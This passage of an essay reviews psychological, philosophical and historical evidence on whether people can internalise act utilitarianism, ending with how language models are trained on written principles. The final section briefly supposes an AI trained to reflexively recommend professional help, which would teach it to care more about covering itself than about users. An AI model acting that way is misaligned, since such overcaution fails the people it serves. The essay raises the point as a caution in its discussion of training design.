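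The participants may simply have thought that the experimenter wanted them to carry on as before. They had no reason to believe that the number of spots on a die mattered morally, and only the word "correct" connected the spots to morality. They applied the rule to new pictures of the same dilemma a few minutes after learning it, which is a very easy test of whether they could extend it to new cases.

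### Learning from what happens

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,328 participants in total, that taught people through consequences without telling them which choices were correct. Each participant made decisions in 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records in order to convict tax evaders, and learned the outcome of each before moving on to the next. In every dilemma, a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. For one group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, while for the other group it was the reverse.

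In the first experiment, with 387 participants, the group for whom weighing costs and benefits worked chose the option it favoured 52 per cent of the time in the first dilemma and 68 per cent in the last. In the group for whom following rules worked, that figure fell from 56 to 44 per cent. The dilemmas differed a good deal, and the rule required action in some and restraint in others, so participants could not have got these results by always saying yes. They extended what they had learned to new cases, in a more demanding test than the one given to the participants who chose between dice.

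The lessons also affected other decisions. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes trials in which volunteers are deliberately infected to speed up vaccine research, and one that supports conventional medical research. The cost-benefit group gave the first charity an average of £97.70, and the rule group gave it £86.73. In the fourth experiment, 727 people took part about two hours later in what looked like a separate study by different researchers. The lessons still influenced their donations and their answers to questions about sacrificing some people for others.

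Maier and colleagues could not detect an effect on donations when they averaged over all 834 participants in the third experiment. They did find one among people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned something general about rules and cost-benefit reasoning, and in the fourth experiment they planned from the start to test for the effect only in such people. Two hours is also a short time compared with a childhood, or even a term of moral philosophy.

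In the second experiment, the researchers also tested feeling, using a measure adapted from Cushman and his colleagues' work on harmless acts such as firing a fake gun. They found no difference between the two groups in how much participants disliked imagining such acts, though there should have been one if participants had come to feel differently about breaking rules against harm. Participants' choices also changed more consistently than their ratings of how morally right an act was. Both results suggest that people mainly learned how to decide, whereas a native act utilitarian would have to judge acts by the theory's criterion of rightness.

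More favourably for the theory, people seemed to learn to weigh costs and benefits more readily than they learned to follow rules. According to the computer models that best fitted the choices in the second experiment, 89 per cent of the cost-benefit group learned about a general way of deciding, compared with 28 per cent of the rule group. Most of the rule group seem to have learned only whether acting or refraining tended to turn out better. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because weighing costs and benefits is a single strategy, whereas there are many moral rules and the relevant one changed from one dilemma to the next. If they are right, the simplicity of act utilitarianism could help a learner who gets prompt and reliable feedback on the results of her choices, though she would seldom get it outside the laboratory.

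The researchers also remark that everyone might be a "consequentialist learner", because even participants who came to follow rules did so after seeing that rules led to good results. This is true of nearly all their participants, but it doesn't mean they are act utilitarians. Each participant judged for herself whether an outcome was good, and she could have cared about fairness or loyalty besides well-being.

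### When a case defeats a principle

People who have never studied moral philosophy often agree with utilitarian statements. In earlier research by Zachary Horne and others, most people strongly endorsed the principle that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Yet almost everybody thinks the surgeon in Transplant must not cut up the healthy patient. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) investigated how thinking about this case affects people's agreement with the principle.

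In the first of two experiments, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. For half of them the last story was Transplant, and for the others it had nothing to do with morality. They then marked how far they agreed with several statements, including the utilitarian principle, on a sliding scale. The scale had no numbers, so that people would find it hard to remember and repeat their answers. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and marked it again. Those who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. The decline in this difference was too small to be reliable.

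People may have lowered their ratings just to look consistent with the verdict they had given a minute earlier. In the second experiment, Horne and colleagues therefore asked some participants about the principle only after the delay. They analysed responses from the 117 people who returned, out of 373 who began. If we picked at random one person who had read Transplant and one who had not, the one who had not would rate the principle higher six hours later about 80 per cent of the time. Among people who had not rated the principle before, the figure was 67 per cent. So reading one story changed what people thought of the principle even when nobody prompted them to compare the two.

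About two thirds of the participants dropped out of each experiment, although the first ratings of those who returned had not differed reliably from those of the dropouts. It is also unclear whether participants gave up a utilitarian belief or never had one. Someone may endorse taking "whatever means necessary" while thinking of breaking down doors and commandeering boats, then realize on reading Transplant that killing is a means too.

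On either interpretation, participants' agreement with the stated principle weakened while their verdict on the case held. Horne and colleagues were measuring an express principle, and it proved weaker than the operative ones. If a new convert's belief in act utilitarianism is only as firm as these participants' agreement with its slogan, one vivid example could undo it, and philosophers who dislike the theory have many. Unlike these participants, though, a professed utilitarian usually has the standard reply about unreliable intuitions ready.

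May describes a similar process on a much larger scale. Many Americans who disapproved of homosexuality discovered that a daughter, a friend or a colleague was gay. They could not keep respecting that person's relationship while rejecting others just like it, so they came to accept gay people in general. Polls show the change across age groups and religious denominations, so a new generation raised differently can explain only a small part of it, and adults evidently can revise a moral view thoroughly.

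### A class about eating meat

Most experiments on moral argument measure what people say, but Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, also looked at what students bought for lunch. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, and the other read an article by Peter Singer about giving to charity. Each student then had one 50-minute discussion class on the topic and could watch a short video.

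About a week later, 43 per cent of the students in the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group included meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

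Of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, partly because his earlier research had found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors do but report eating about as much of it. The result is more convincing because it went against Schwitzgebel's prediction. The researchers also found no sign of a return to meat in the two months for which they had data, according to an early report of the study that the philosophy news site Daily Nous covered in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*.

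Schwitzgebel and colleagues later gave Rachels's essay to 730 students in three more large classes, and showed half of them a video with footage of factory farms. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases, and from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger ones. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* also cites similar results from a separate team, Jalil and colleagues. All three studies took place at universities in southern California, where students who want to avoid meat can probably find other food.

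This is the strongest evidence that a written moral argument can change what people do, and the change lasted far longer than the six hours in the Transplant experiments. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they do not know which part of the teaching caused it. The assistants who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians, and some told their students so. The students may have been persuaded more by a vegetarian they liked than by the argument.

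The students also did not have to learn a new principle. Nearly everyone already thinks it is bad to make animals suffer without a good reason, and the class may have helped the students apply that belief to eating hamburgers. A more direct test of act utilitarianism would have been whether the students who read Singer's article gave up luxuries and sent the money to people in poverty, but the researchers tracked food purchases, not donations. On the tests of native competence, the drop in meat purchases suggests that some students' motives changed, at least a little. It does not show whether a student now felt uneasy at the sight of a burger or still wanted one as much as before and resisted by reminding herself of the essay.

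Oktar and others, cited by Kusev and colleagues, found that a whole course in moral philosophy changed some students' moral views, mainly because the students came to rely less on intuition. Greater deliberation did not explain the change, though it was associated with more confidence in their judgments. A student who has learned to distrust her horror at the push still feels it, and some other intuition would have to replace it for her to hold act utilitarianism natively.

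### Distraction and foreign languages

People who can state a principle may still not have reasoned from it. Keeping people's minds busy while they judge is one way to test whether their verdicts need conscious thought. In 2008 Greene and colleagues had people judge dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The distraction slowed people when they approved of harming one person to save several, but not when they disapproved. It did not change how many approved.

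Greene took this as evidence that people reach the utilitarian verdict by controlled reasoning and the opposite one by intuition. The evidence has not held up very well. In 2016 Gustav Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that neither distraction nor time pressure affected their verdicts in trolley dilemmas. Even if Greene's result is correct, it comes from people with ordinary upbringings. A native act utilitarian should show the opposite pattern. Distraction should slow her down only if, for some reason, she was about to reject the push.

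Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people are also more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the story in a foreign language. The language makes little difference to the switch case. In 2017, Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues found that a foreign language seems to weaken people's reaction against breaking a moral rule, rather than making them think harder or care more about the outcome.

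The effect is useful here because it seems to weaken the influence of some of what people learned in childhood. Most people first hear "don't push" in the language they speak at home, often in a raised voice, and the same words carry less feeling in a language learned at school. A convert to act utilitarianism who grew up speaking Finnish and studied Bentham in English might find it easier to approve of the push in English. A girl who had learned the theory at home in Finnish, from parents who were upset when she failed to help, ought to feel more strongly that the bystander should push when the story is in Finnish than when it is in English.

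## People and communities that have lived by a stated moral theory

The longest teaching experiment followed people for a couple of months, but some people have held a written moral theory for decades, and a few communities have organised themselves around one. Surveys can show how much of act utilitarianism adults accept, and whether professional philosophers behave as they say people should. We have to rely on a few histories to learn what happens when parents bring up a child on a theory. John Stuart Mill's is the best known.

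### The two parts of utilitarianism

Most research on utilitarian judgment asks people whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that this covers only one part of the theory, which they call instrumental harm. The other part is impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's well-being matters equally and that people should therefore make large sacrifices for strangers. A psychopath might accept the first part but not the second, and be willing to kill one person to save several but never give to charity.

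To measure the two parts separately, the researchers wrote 94 statements and asked eleven philosophers, including Singer, to comment on them. They gave a revised list of 77 to 960 people online and kept nine, whose answers formed two clusters. These nine make up the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, on which people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Five concern impartial beneficence, including the claims that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed and that failing to help is as wrong as actively harming. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

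The table gives results from a second group of 282 American adults. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| People who averaged 5 or more | 16% | 5% |
| Correlation with sympathy for others | .33 | −.16 |
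| Correlation with psychopathic traits | None reliable | .30 |
| Correlation with how much of a $100 bonus they said they would give away | .40 | .03 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average person mildly disagrees with both parts of utilitarianism. Only about 4 per cent of people averaged 5 or more across the nine statements. The two parts are also barely correlated (.14 in this group and .04 in the larger one). Sympathetic people tend to accept impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, so the temperament that would help a girl learn one part of the theory might well make the other harder to learn.

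However, the correlation between the two parts was .75 among 81 people who worked on moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students. Those who called themselves act utilitarians scored higher on both parts than most of those who believed in duties that do not depend on results.

Kahane and colleagues suggest two explanations. Philosophical arguments may have led people who accepted one part of the theory to accept the other. A student who starts with great sympathy for strangers might accept instrumental harm for the sake of consistency, while one who starts with little aversion to harm might later adopt an impartial aim. Or moral philosophy may attract the few people who already accept both. The correlation was about as strong among the graduate students as among their seniors, which counts against a slow effect of professional life. But graduate students have already studied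 philosophy for several years, so this doesn't rule out an effect of education. To find out, someone would have to test the same students before their first philosophy lecture and again years later.

If arguments led these philosophers to combine the two parts, they are converts to at least one of them. But in a community of native act utilitarians, we would expect people who had never read any philosophy to accept both.

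Even a perfect score would not show that someone was a native act utilitarian, because agreeing with general statements is mainly evidence of express principles. The scale also leaves out some of what makes the theory unusual. The researchers tried out statements about lying and breaking promises but dropped them, partly because hardly anyone thinks such acts are always wrong. A person could therefore get the highest score and still side with Ross about the promise. No item on the scale covers whether she would sacrifice twenty people to save twenty-one.

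### Effective altruists

The largest group of people who try to live by something like impartial beneficence is probably the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence to decide where their money and work will do the most good. Many have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity. To show how unusual this is, Kahane and colleagues cite British figures from the mid-2010s, when the median donation was £168 a year and a tenth of the median salary was about £2,700. In the movement's own 2019 survey, about 70 per cent of respondents chose utilitarianism as the moral philosophy closest to theirs, and roughly another 11 per cent chose another form of consequentialism.

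These people profess the theory and make real sacrifices, but a pledge to give a tenth is a simple rule of the kind Hare recommended. It requires less than act utilitarianism does, and someone can keep it without ever comparing the results of two acts. The movement's leaders also commonly advise members to be honest and respect other people's rights even when breaking these rules looks useful. Because of this advice, we can't tell from a member's honesty whether she values honesty for its own sake or for its effects.

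Whether people join effective altruism seems to depend a good deal on what they were like beforehand. Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that interest in it correlated with both concern for distant strangers and a preference for effective help over help that feels good. The two traits were only weakly related, so few people had much of both. Julia Wise, a social worker described in Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning* (2015), apparently did. She had believed since she was young that she was not entitled to care more for herself than for anyone else. She once cried after her boyfriend bought her a candied apple, because the money could have gone to someone who needed it more. Later the couple decided in advance how much to give away, so that she could spend the rest without agonising over each purchase.

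Her tears are better evidence of internalisation than a questionnaire answer, because people don't usually choose to cry. But they don't show that a written theory produced the feeling. If she felt this way before she knew of the movement, she found a theory that suited her conscience, and most people who read the same theory wouldn't be upset about an apple.

### How ethics professors behave

People who teach moral theories have had ample opportunity to internalise one. Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the classes about eating meat, and Joshua Rust have studied whether philosophy professors who specialise in ethics behave better than their colleagues. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews 18 measures, including whether professors vote, answer students' emails, pay their conference fees and stay in touch with their mothers.

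Fifteen of the measures showed no reliable difference between ethicists and other philosophers. Two measures of charity gave mixed results. Ethicists did worse on one measure, since ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. When the researchers gave 17 of the measures equal weight, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time, and other philosophers 31.0 per cent.

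Most of these norms belong to ordinary morality, so the results are a poor test of whether anyone has internalised utilitarianism. The norms about meat and charity are a better test, because Singer and other utilitarians have made unusual demands about both. The table shows what professors at American universities told the researchers in 2009, where "meat" means the meat of mammals.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
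|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating meat as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said a typical professor need not give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Had given at least 3 per cent of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Correlation between what they thought professors should give and what they gave | .33 | .46 | .62 |

Ethicists had much stricter views than professors outside philosophy but behaved only slightly differently. For example, they were three times as likely to condemn eating meat, but not much less likely to have eaten it at dinner. Ethicists' opinions about charity predicted their behaviour less well than other professors' opinions did.

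*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), an early draft of the research, also groups philosophers by the theory they found most appealing. Those who favoured consequentialism were no more likely than the rest to condemn eating meat or to avoid it. There were fewer than sixty of them, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, and a consequentialist need not be a utilitarian. But if the theory had come to guide most of them, it is surprising that it made no detectable difference to what they ate.

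Voting data suggest that behaviour can also shape moral opinions. Ethicists voted as often as other professors, but their opinions about whether voting is good matched their own voting records more closely, with a correlation of .36 compared with .01 for professors outside philosophy. The simplest explanation, according to Schwitzgebel and Rust, is that philosophical reflection brings people's opinions into line with their habits without changing the habits. The operative principle would then be shaping the express one, which is the opposite of internalisation.

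Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on nearly every issue, and on some issues they and other philosophers had more lenient views than other professors. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported behaving accordingly. This fits the smaller changes among Schwitzgebel's students, although some vegetarians might take up ethics partly because they already care about animals.

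Most of these figures are self-reported, a weakness they share with surveys of effective altruists. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors emails that appeared to come from students. Of the 122 professors who received three of these emails and claimed to answer every student's email, only 31 per cent replied to all three. Some said afterwards that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they knew. Even so, it would be unwise to take people's word for how far they live by a theory.

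### Whether the old intuitions go away

An act utilitarian should give the same answer about the footbridge case whether she hears it before or after the switch case, because the order changes nobody's well-being. Other people's answers do depend on the order. For example, people who have just condemned pushing the man off the footbridge tend to be less willing to approve of diverting the trolley. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people, and that it also changed which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse. *A Linguistic Analogy* uses such results against Mikhail, since a mind that correctly applied fixed rules to each story should reach the same judgments in either order.

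In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to remove the effect of order by making some philosophers wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case. This did not help. Philosophers were also subject to a well-known effect of wording, despite their training. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's original experiment, a disease threatens 600 people. People prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble on saving everyone, but their preference tends to reverse when they hear that 400 will certainly die. The outcomes are identical, so a utilitarian has no reason to change her mind. Later studies have confirmed the effect of order on philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

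These philosophers held different theories, and nobody has published a comparable study of committed act utilitarians alone. Utilitarians' answers might well be steadier, but that wouldn't show that they no longer have the contrary reaction, which is the question here, because they could be remembering the theory's verdict. Singer advises distrusting the common reaction to the push, which suggests that most utilitarians still have it.

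Singer's critics often mention that when his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he and his sister paid for carers, although the money could have done far more good elsewhere. Asked about this in 1999, he said that the question was perhaps harder than he had thought, because "it is different when it's your mother". He has never claimed to live up to his theory completely, and the decision was not his alone. Still, after decades of defending impartiality, he evidently had partial moral feelings and acted on them. He could judge by his theory that the money should have gone elsewhere, as Railton's Juan does about his visit to Linda, but that judgment would go against a feeling that a native act utilitarian would not have.

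### Mill's education

All these adults learned ordinary morality first. John Stuart Mill, born in 1806, came closer than anyone else on record to learning utilitarianism from the beginning. His father, James Mill, a friend and ally of Bentham, taught him at home and raised him without religion. According to Mill's *Autobiography* (1873), he started Greek at three, Latin at about eight, logic at twelve and political economy at thirteen. James made him try to work things out for himself before explaining them. James also kept him away from other boys, partly to protect him from what James considered vulgar ways of thinking and feeling.

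John Stuart Mill says that he had always been taught to apply Bentham's standard of the greatest happiness. But the moral teaching he describes sounds more like that of ancient Greece. His father admired justice, self-control, truthfulness, perseverance and hard work, and conveyed this in short remarks as occasions arose, with either solemn encouragement or stern contempt. A boy who hears his father despise laziness learns that it is contemptible, but not necessarily that it is bad only because it reduces the total happiness. James Mill may have approved of these virtues for their results, but his son would have encountered them long before he could follow that argument.

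At fifteen, Mill read a French version of Bentham's work on legislation, edited by Étienne Dumont, and his reaction suggests that the theory had not been guiding him until then. He says that the standard, although familiar, struck him with the force of something new, and that by the last volume he "had become a different being". He now had, by his account, a creed and even, in one sense of the word, a religion. The following winter he founded a small Utilitarian Society with other young men. Mill describes the experience as a convert would. A native speaker who reads a grammar of her own language may be interested to see the rules set out, but she doesn't feel that she has become somebody else.

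In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and felt that he had nothing left to live for. He described himself as having "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail", and carried on working mechanically through the winter.

Mill's explanation relies on his father's psychology, in which people come to desire things by associating them with pleasure:

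1. A good education should make a child associate pleasure with whatever benefits everyone, and pain with whatever harms them.
2. His teachers had relied on praise and blame, reward and punishment to create these associations.
3. Such associations are artificial, because nothing in the general good itself connects it with a child's pleasure at being praised.
4. The habit of analysis breaks associations that have no natural basis, by showing that the two things can come apart.
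5. His education had made analysis a habit before the associations were strong enough to survive it.
6. So he still believed that the general happiness was the right aim, but no longer wanted it.

If he was right, parents who want to raise an act utilitarian face a problem. They need their daughter to reason well about consequences, but she may use the same skill to discover that she cares about strangers only because her father used to smile when she did. A child could discover the same about honesty, so the problem applies to any morality that parents teach by praise. Common morality may hold up better because it also draws on affection for family and friends, which survives a good deal of analysis.

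Mill began to recover when he read the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel. He wept at a passage in which Marmontel, still a boy, loses his father and resolves to take his place in the family. Mill was relieved that he could still feel something. Two years after the crisis began, he read Wordsworth's poems, which he called a medicine for his state of mind. He concluded that people find happiness only by aiming at something else for its own sake, such as an art or other people's good. Railton's tennis player learns a similar lesson about winning. Mill also concluded that education must cultivate feeling as well as analysis. He still valued analysis and still believed that happiness is the test of all rules of conduct.

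Mill's crisis is therefore some evidence that a child can grow up with the principle and fail to acquire the motive, which is the failure the test of feelings and motives is designed to detect. It is no evidence that he came to find utilitarianism false. Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because he lost his pleasure in everything, including music and his favourite books, as people often do when they are depressed. He also had a demanding job at the East India Company, had been editing an enormous manuscript of Bentham's, and had a father who, by his account, showed his children little tenderness. Any of these might have made him ill even if he had had a different moral education. He wrote most of the account when he was nearly fifty and already had a theory of what had gone wrong. He also had no children of his own, so we can't learn from him whether the morality would have passed to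 a second generation.

### The Mohists

Mill's circle of young utilitarians never reached ten members. More than two thousand years earlier, China had a much larger movement with a written doctrine of impartial concern. Its founder, Mozi, taught in the late fifth century BCE, and the movement lasted roughly two centuries. His followers, the Mohists, judged practices by whether they benefited everyone in the world, and counted wealth, a large population and social order as benefits. Their central doctrine was *jian ai*, usually translated as "inclusive care" or "impartial care". According to the *Mozi*, the collection of the movement's writings, people harm one another because they care about their own families and states at the expense of others. They should instead have as much regard for other people's families and states as for their own.

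Mohist ethics is one of the earliest forms of consequentialism. It differs from act utilitarianism because the Mohists defined benefits as conditions of a society, not sums of individual well-being, and mostly assessed general practices instead of single acts. They still wanted children to honour their parents. In one of their arguments, a man leaving on a dangerous journey must choose somebody to look after his family. Even a man who mocked impartial care, they said, would leave his parents with a friend who practised it.

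The Mohists organised themselves under a leader whom they obeyed, trained to defend besieged towns, and found posts for members with rulers who might listen to them. The *Mozi* acknowledges how hard it was to get people to act on what they had learned. A disciple called Sheng Chuo served a general who attacked a neighbouring state three times, and he went along each time, although the Mohists condemned aggression. Mozi had him dismissed, saying that Sheng Chuo knew the doctrine perfectly well but had put his salary first.

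Others kept to their principles despite terrible loss. *The Annals of Lü Buwei*, a compilation from the third century BCE, describes a Mohist leader, Fu Tun, whose only son killed a man. The king of Qin pitied Fu Tun because he was old, and pardoned the son. Fu Tun replied that Mohist law required killers to die, and he had his son executed. If the story is true, a stated principle overcame one of the strongest feelings people have. But the principle was a fixed law, and Fu Tun did not ask whether this execution would do more good than harm. The *Annals* also praises him for enduring the loss of what he loved, which implies that he still loved his son.

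Mozi thought people would adopt impartial care within a generation if rulers encouraged it with praise, rewards and punishments. As evidence that people could change this quickly, he cited the courtiers of a king of Chu who admired slim waists. They ate one meal a day and had to steady themselves against the wall to stand up, and Mozi said impartial care was easier than that. But the courtiers were trying to please the king, and presumably ate normally again under the next one. The example shows that incentives can change how people act, but it doesn't show that they can make people care impartially.

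### Mencius and the two roots

The most famous criticism of the Mohists concerns a man whose conduct did not match his doctrine. The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, thought that people naturally care most about their families and can extend this care outwards. In passage 3A5 of the *Mencius*, a Mohist called Yi Zhi asks to meet him, and they argue through a go-between.

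Mohists recommended cheap funerals because lavish burials and long mourning used up wealth and kept people from work. Mencius objects that Yi Zhi, a Mohist, gave his own parents a lavish burial, and so treated them in a way that his doctrine despised. Yi Zhi answers that care should have no degrees, but that people begin practising it with their parents. Mencius asks whether he really thinks that a man feels the same affection for his neighbour's baby as for his brother's. He says that Heaven gives living things one root, but that Yi Zhi has two.

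Commentators disagree about what the two roots are. The twelfth-century Confucian Zhu Xi thought that Mencius was accusing Yi Zhi of treating other people's parents as equal to his own. David Nivison, in *Two Roots or One?* (1980), proposed that one root is Yi Zhi's natural feeling and the other is a doctrine he had accepted because of arguments. On Nivison's reading, Mencius was describing a convert whose stated principle had not come to guide his actions. Yi Zhi accepted that all people deserve equal care, but his feelings led him to bury his parents handsomely.

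Mencius then explains how burial began. In ancient times, he says, some people threw their dead parents into a ditch. One man later passed by and saw foxes and flies at the bodies. Sweat broke out on his forehead, and he could not look. The sweat came from his heart and was not for anyone else's benefit. He went home for a basket and a spade. This is an early argument that morality must grow from untaught reactions, and it resembles what believers in an innate moral faculty say about the aversion to the push. When Yi Zhi hears the story, he looks thoughtful and admits that he has learned something.

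The Mohists deserve a fairer hearing than they get in this story, because their opponents told it and chose its ending. Yi Zhi's answer is also quite reasonable. As many utilitarians have since argued, equal concern for everybody is compatible with each person looking after those nearest to him. The example of the man with the basket gives little support to expensive funerals. He needed to cover his parents' bodies, and the Mohists never objected to that. Their rules allowed more than he gave his parents, including three sets of clothes, a coffin three inches thick, and a grave deep enough to contain the smell.

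Mencius has a point about the neighbour's baby. Yi Zhi could hold that both babies deserve equal care and still feel more for his nephew, and the *Mozi* contains little advice on how to change the feeling. Later Mohists may have drawn back from some consequences of their doctrine. A damaged and much-disputed passage in their writings says that killing one person to preserve the world is not killing one to benefit the world, but that killing oneself to preserve the world is killing oneself to benefit it. On one interpretation, these Mohists thought that people may sacrifice themselves for the general good but may not sacrifice others. If so, even after generations of teaching that benefit to the world is the standard, they made the same distinction as most people who reject the footbridge push.

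The Mohist movement died out after the unification of China in 221 BCE. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, had already judged the Mohist way of life too harsh and doubted that other people could bear it, even if Mozi could. But much of the Mohists' work had come from wars between states, and the new empire had no use for independent experts in defending towns, so their disappearance doesn't prove that their way of life was too hard for people to follow. The Mohists are limited evidence on whether a stated theory can be learned as a native morality, because those we know about joined as adults, in a society that taught children to put their parents first, and no surviving text describes how a Mohist child learned right and wrong.

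### Growing up on a kibbutz

Researchers have studied children raised in Israel's kibbutzim, communities with a written ideal. The first kibbutz began in 1910. The founders were mostly young socialists from eastern Europe who owned everything in common, shared work and income, and wanted their children to grow up without the habits of a society based on property. For much of the twentieth century, most kibbutz children slept from infancy in children's houses, where trained caretakers looked after them in groups of the same age. They spent a few hours with their parents each day.

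The founders of the kibbutz chose their moral theory, as did effective altruists and ethics professors, but the founders' children were born into the community. If those children natively acquired a morality of sharing, it was not because they were the sort of people who join such communities. However, the kibbutz ideal was equality, and members mostly applied it to one another, so the children were not learning to count every stranger's welfare equally.

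The anthropologist Melford Spiro lived on a kibbutz in the early 1950s and described its children in *Children of the Kibbutz* (1958). The toddlers fought over toys and insisted that things were "mine", like toddlers elsewhere, even though the adults disapproved of private property. Older children had learned to share, and most of those who had grown up by then wanted to stay and supported common ownership. So the community passed on much of its ideal by ordinary upbringing, which is the sixth working test. But the children first had to overcome this possessiveness. If a toddler's "mine" is already a claim about what is fair, and not only a wish, then the case fails the test of having no earlier morality.

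Spiro also noticed that young people who had grown up in the same children's group did not marry one another. They said they felt like brothers and sisters. No rule of the kibbutz forbade such marriages, and some parents would have welcomed them. The way the children were raised apparently gave them an attitude that nobody had tried to teach. Children raised by utilitarian parents might also pick up attitudes that their parents did not expect.

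For *Development of Social-Moral Reasoning Among Kibbutz Adolescents* (1985), John Snarey, Joseph Reimer and Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed 92 adolescents about Kohlberg's moral dilemmas, such as Heinz's, and interviewed many of them again over the following years. The adolescents moved up through Kohlberg's stages in the usual order, and their scores compared well with those of Americans and Turks of similar ages. But the scoring manual, which relied heavily on American interviews, did not properly cover some of their arguments, particularly those about equality and what members of a community owe one another.

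This suggests that children can absorb an ideological community's reasons and apply them to a new case, since kibbutz children did not have to deal with druggists who overcharged. But these interviews, like all of Kohlberg's, recorded only stated reasons, and an adolescent who had listened to years of talk about equality would naturally mention it. The study doesn't show whether she would have been quick to feel that an unequal division was wrong, or would have felt it more strongly than a girl from Tel Aviv.

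The next generation changed part of the ideal. Spiro returned to the same kibbutz in 1975 and reported in *Gender and Culture* (1979) that women who had grown up in the children's houses wanted more time with their children, and that many wanted them to sleep at home. He had once thought that upbringing could reshape such wishes almost entirely, but he now concluded that some of them came from human nature. By the end of the 1990s nearly all kibbutzim had closed the children's sleeping quarters, and many later gave up equal pay.

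Spiro's conclusion would be discouraging for utilitarian parents, because partiality to one's own children is among the first things an act utilitarian must set aside. But there are other explanations. The kibbutzim left most of the child care, cooking and laundry to women, so a woman could look after other people's children all day and see little of her own. Kibbutz members also read the same newspapers as other Israelis, served in the same army and often married people from outside, and by the 1980s many kibbutzim were deeply in debt. To test whether its children would keep an invented morality, a community would need to shut out most of these influences for several generations, which the kibbutzim never tried to do.

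## Language models trained on written principles

Developers have far more control over what a language model encounters than the founders of the kibbutzim had over what their children read, whom they met and whom they married. Developers can train two copies of a model on different statements of values, then remove both statements and give the copies the same dilemmas, an experiment nobody could run on human twins.

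Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text. They then train this base model further to make it an assistant with a particular character, usually introducing written principles at this stage. By then the model has learned from a lot of human moral writing, so the principles cannot be its first morality. But researchers can still find out whether a written principle continues to guide a model that no longer has the text.

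### Taking the document away

In 2022 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method called Constitutional AI. The "constitution" was a list of principles, and the method had five steps:

1. The model answers a request, criticises its own answer in light of the principles, and rewrites it.
2. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The retrained model gives two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that fits the principles better.
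4. The developers use these choices to train another model, which scores answers.
5. They train the assistant further by rewarding answers that score well, a process called reinforcement learning.

The examples in step 2 contain the request and the improved answer, but not the principles or the criticism. The model therefore learns to immediately give the kind of answer it previously reached by consulting the document. This is a little like proceduralisation in a human learner.

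OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method in which developers show a model the company's safety rules along with a request, and the model reasons about which rules apply and answers. They then remove the rules and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The trained model recalls the relevant rules and reasons from them before it answers, much as a language student might recall "add *-s* after 'she'" before each verb. OpenAI wanted the model to follow its rules accurately and was not trying to make them native, and the model fails the working test of judging without consulting the theory.

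### Why Anthropic prefers judgment to rules

*Claude's Constitution*, which replaced Anthropic's list of principles in January 2026, mostly explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations where it is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

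Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules for two reasons. It thinks Claude is capable enough to use its judgment, as an experienced professional would. It also expects judgment, together with a few well-understood rules, to generalise better than unexplained rules. For example, Anthropic worries that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions, even when this is not in the user's interest, would teach Claude more broadly that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A child whose parents make her apologise whether or not she has done anything wrong may similarly learn that apologies are for placating adults.

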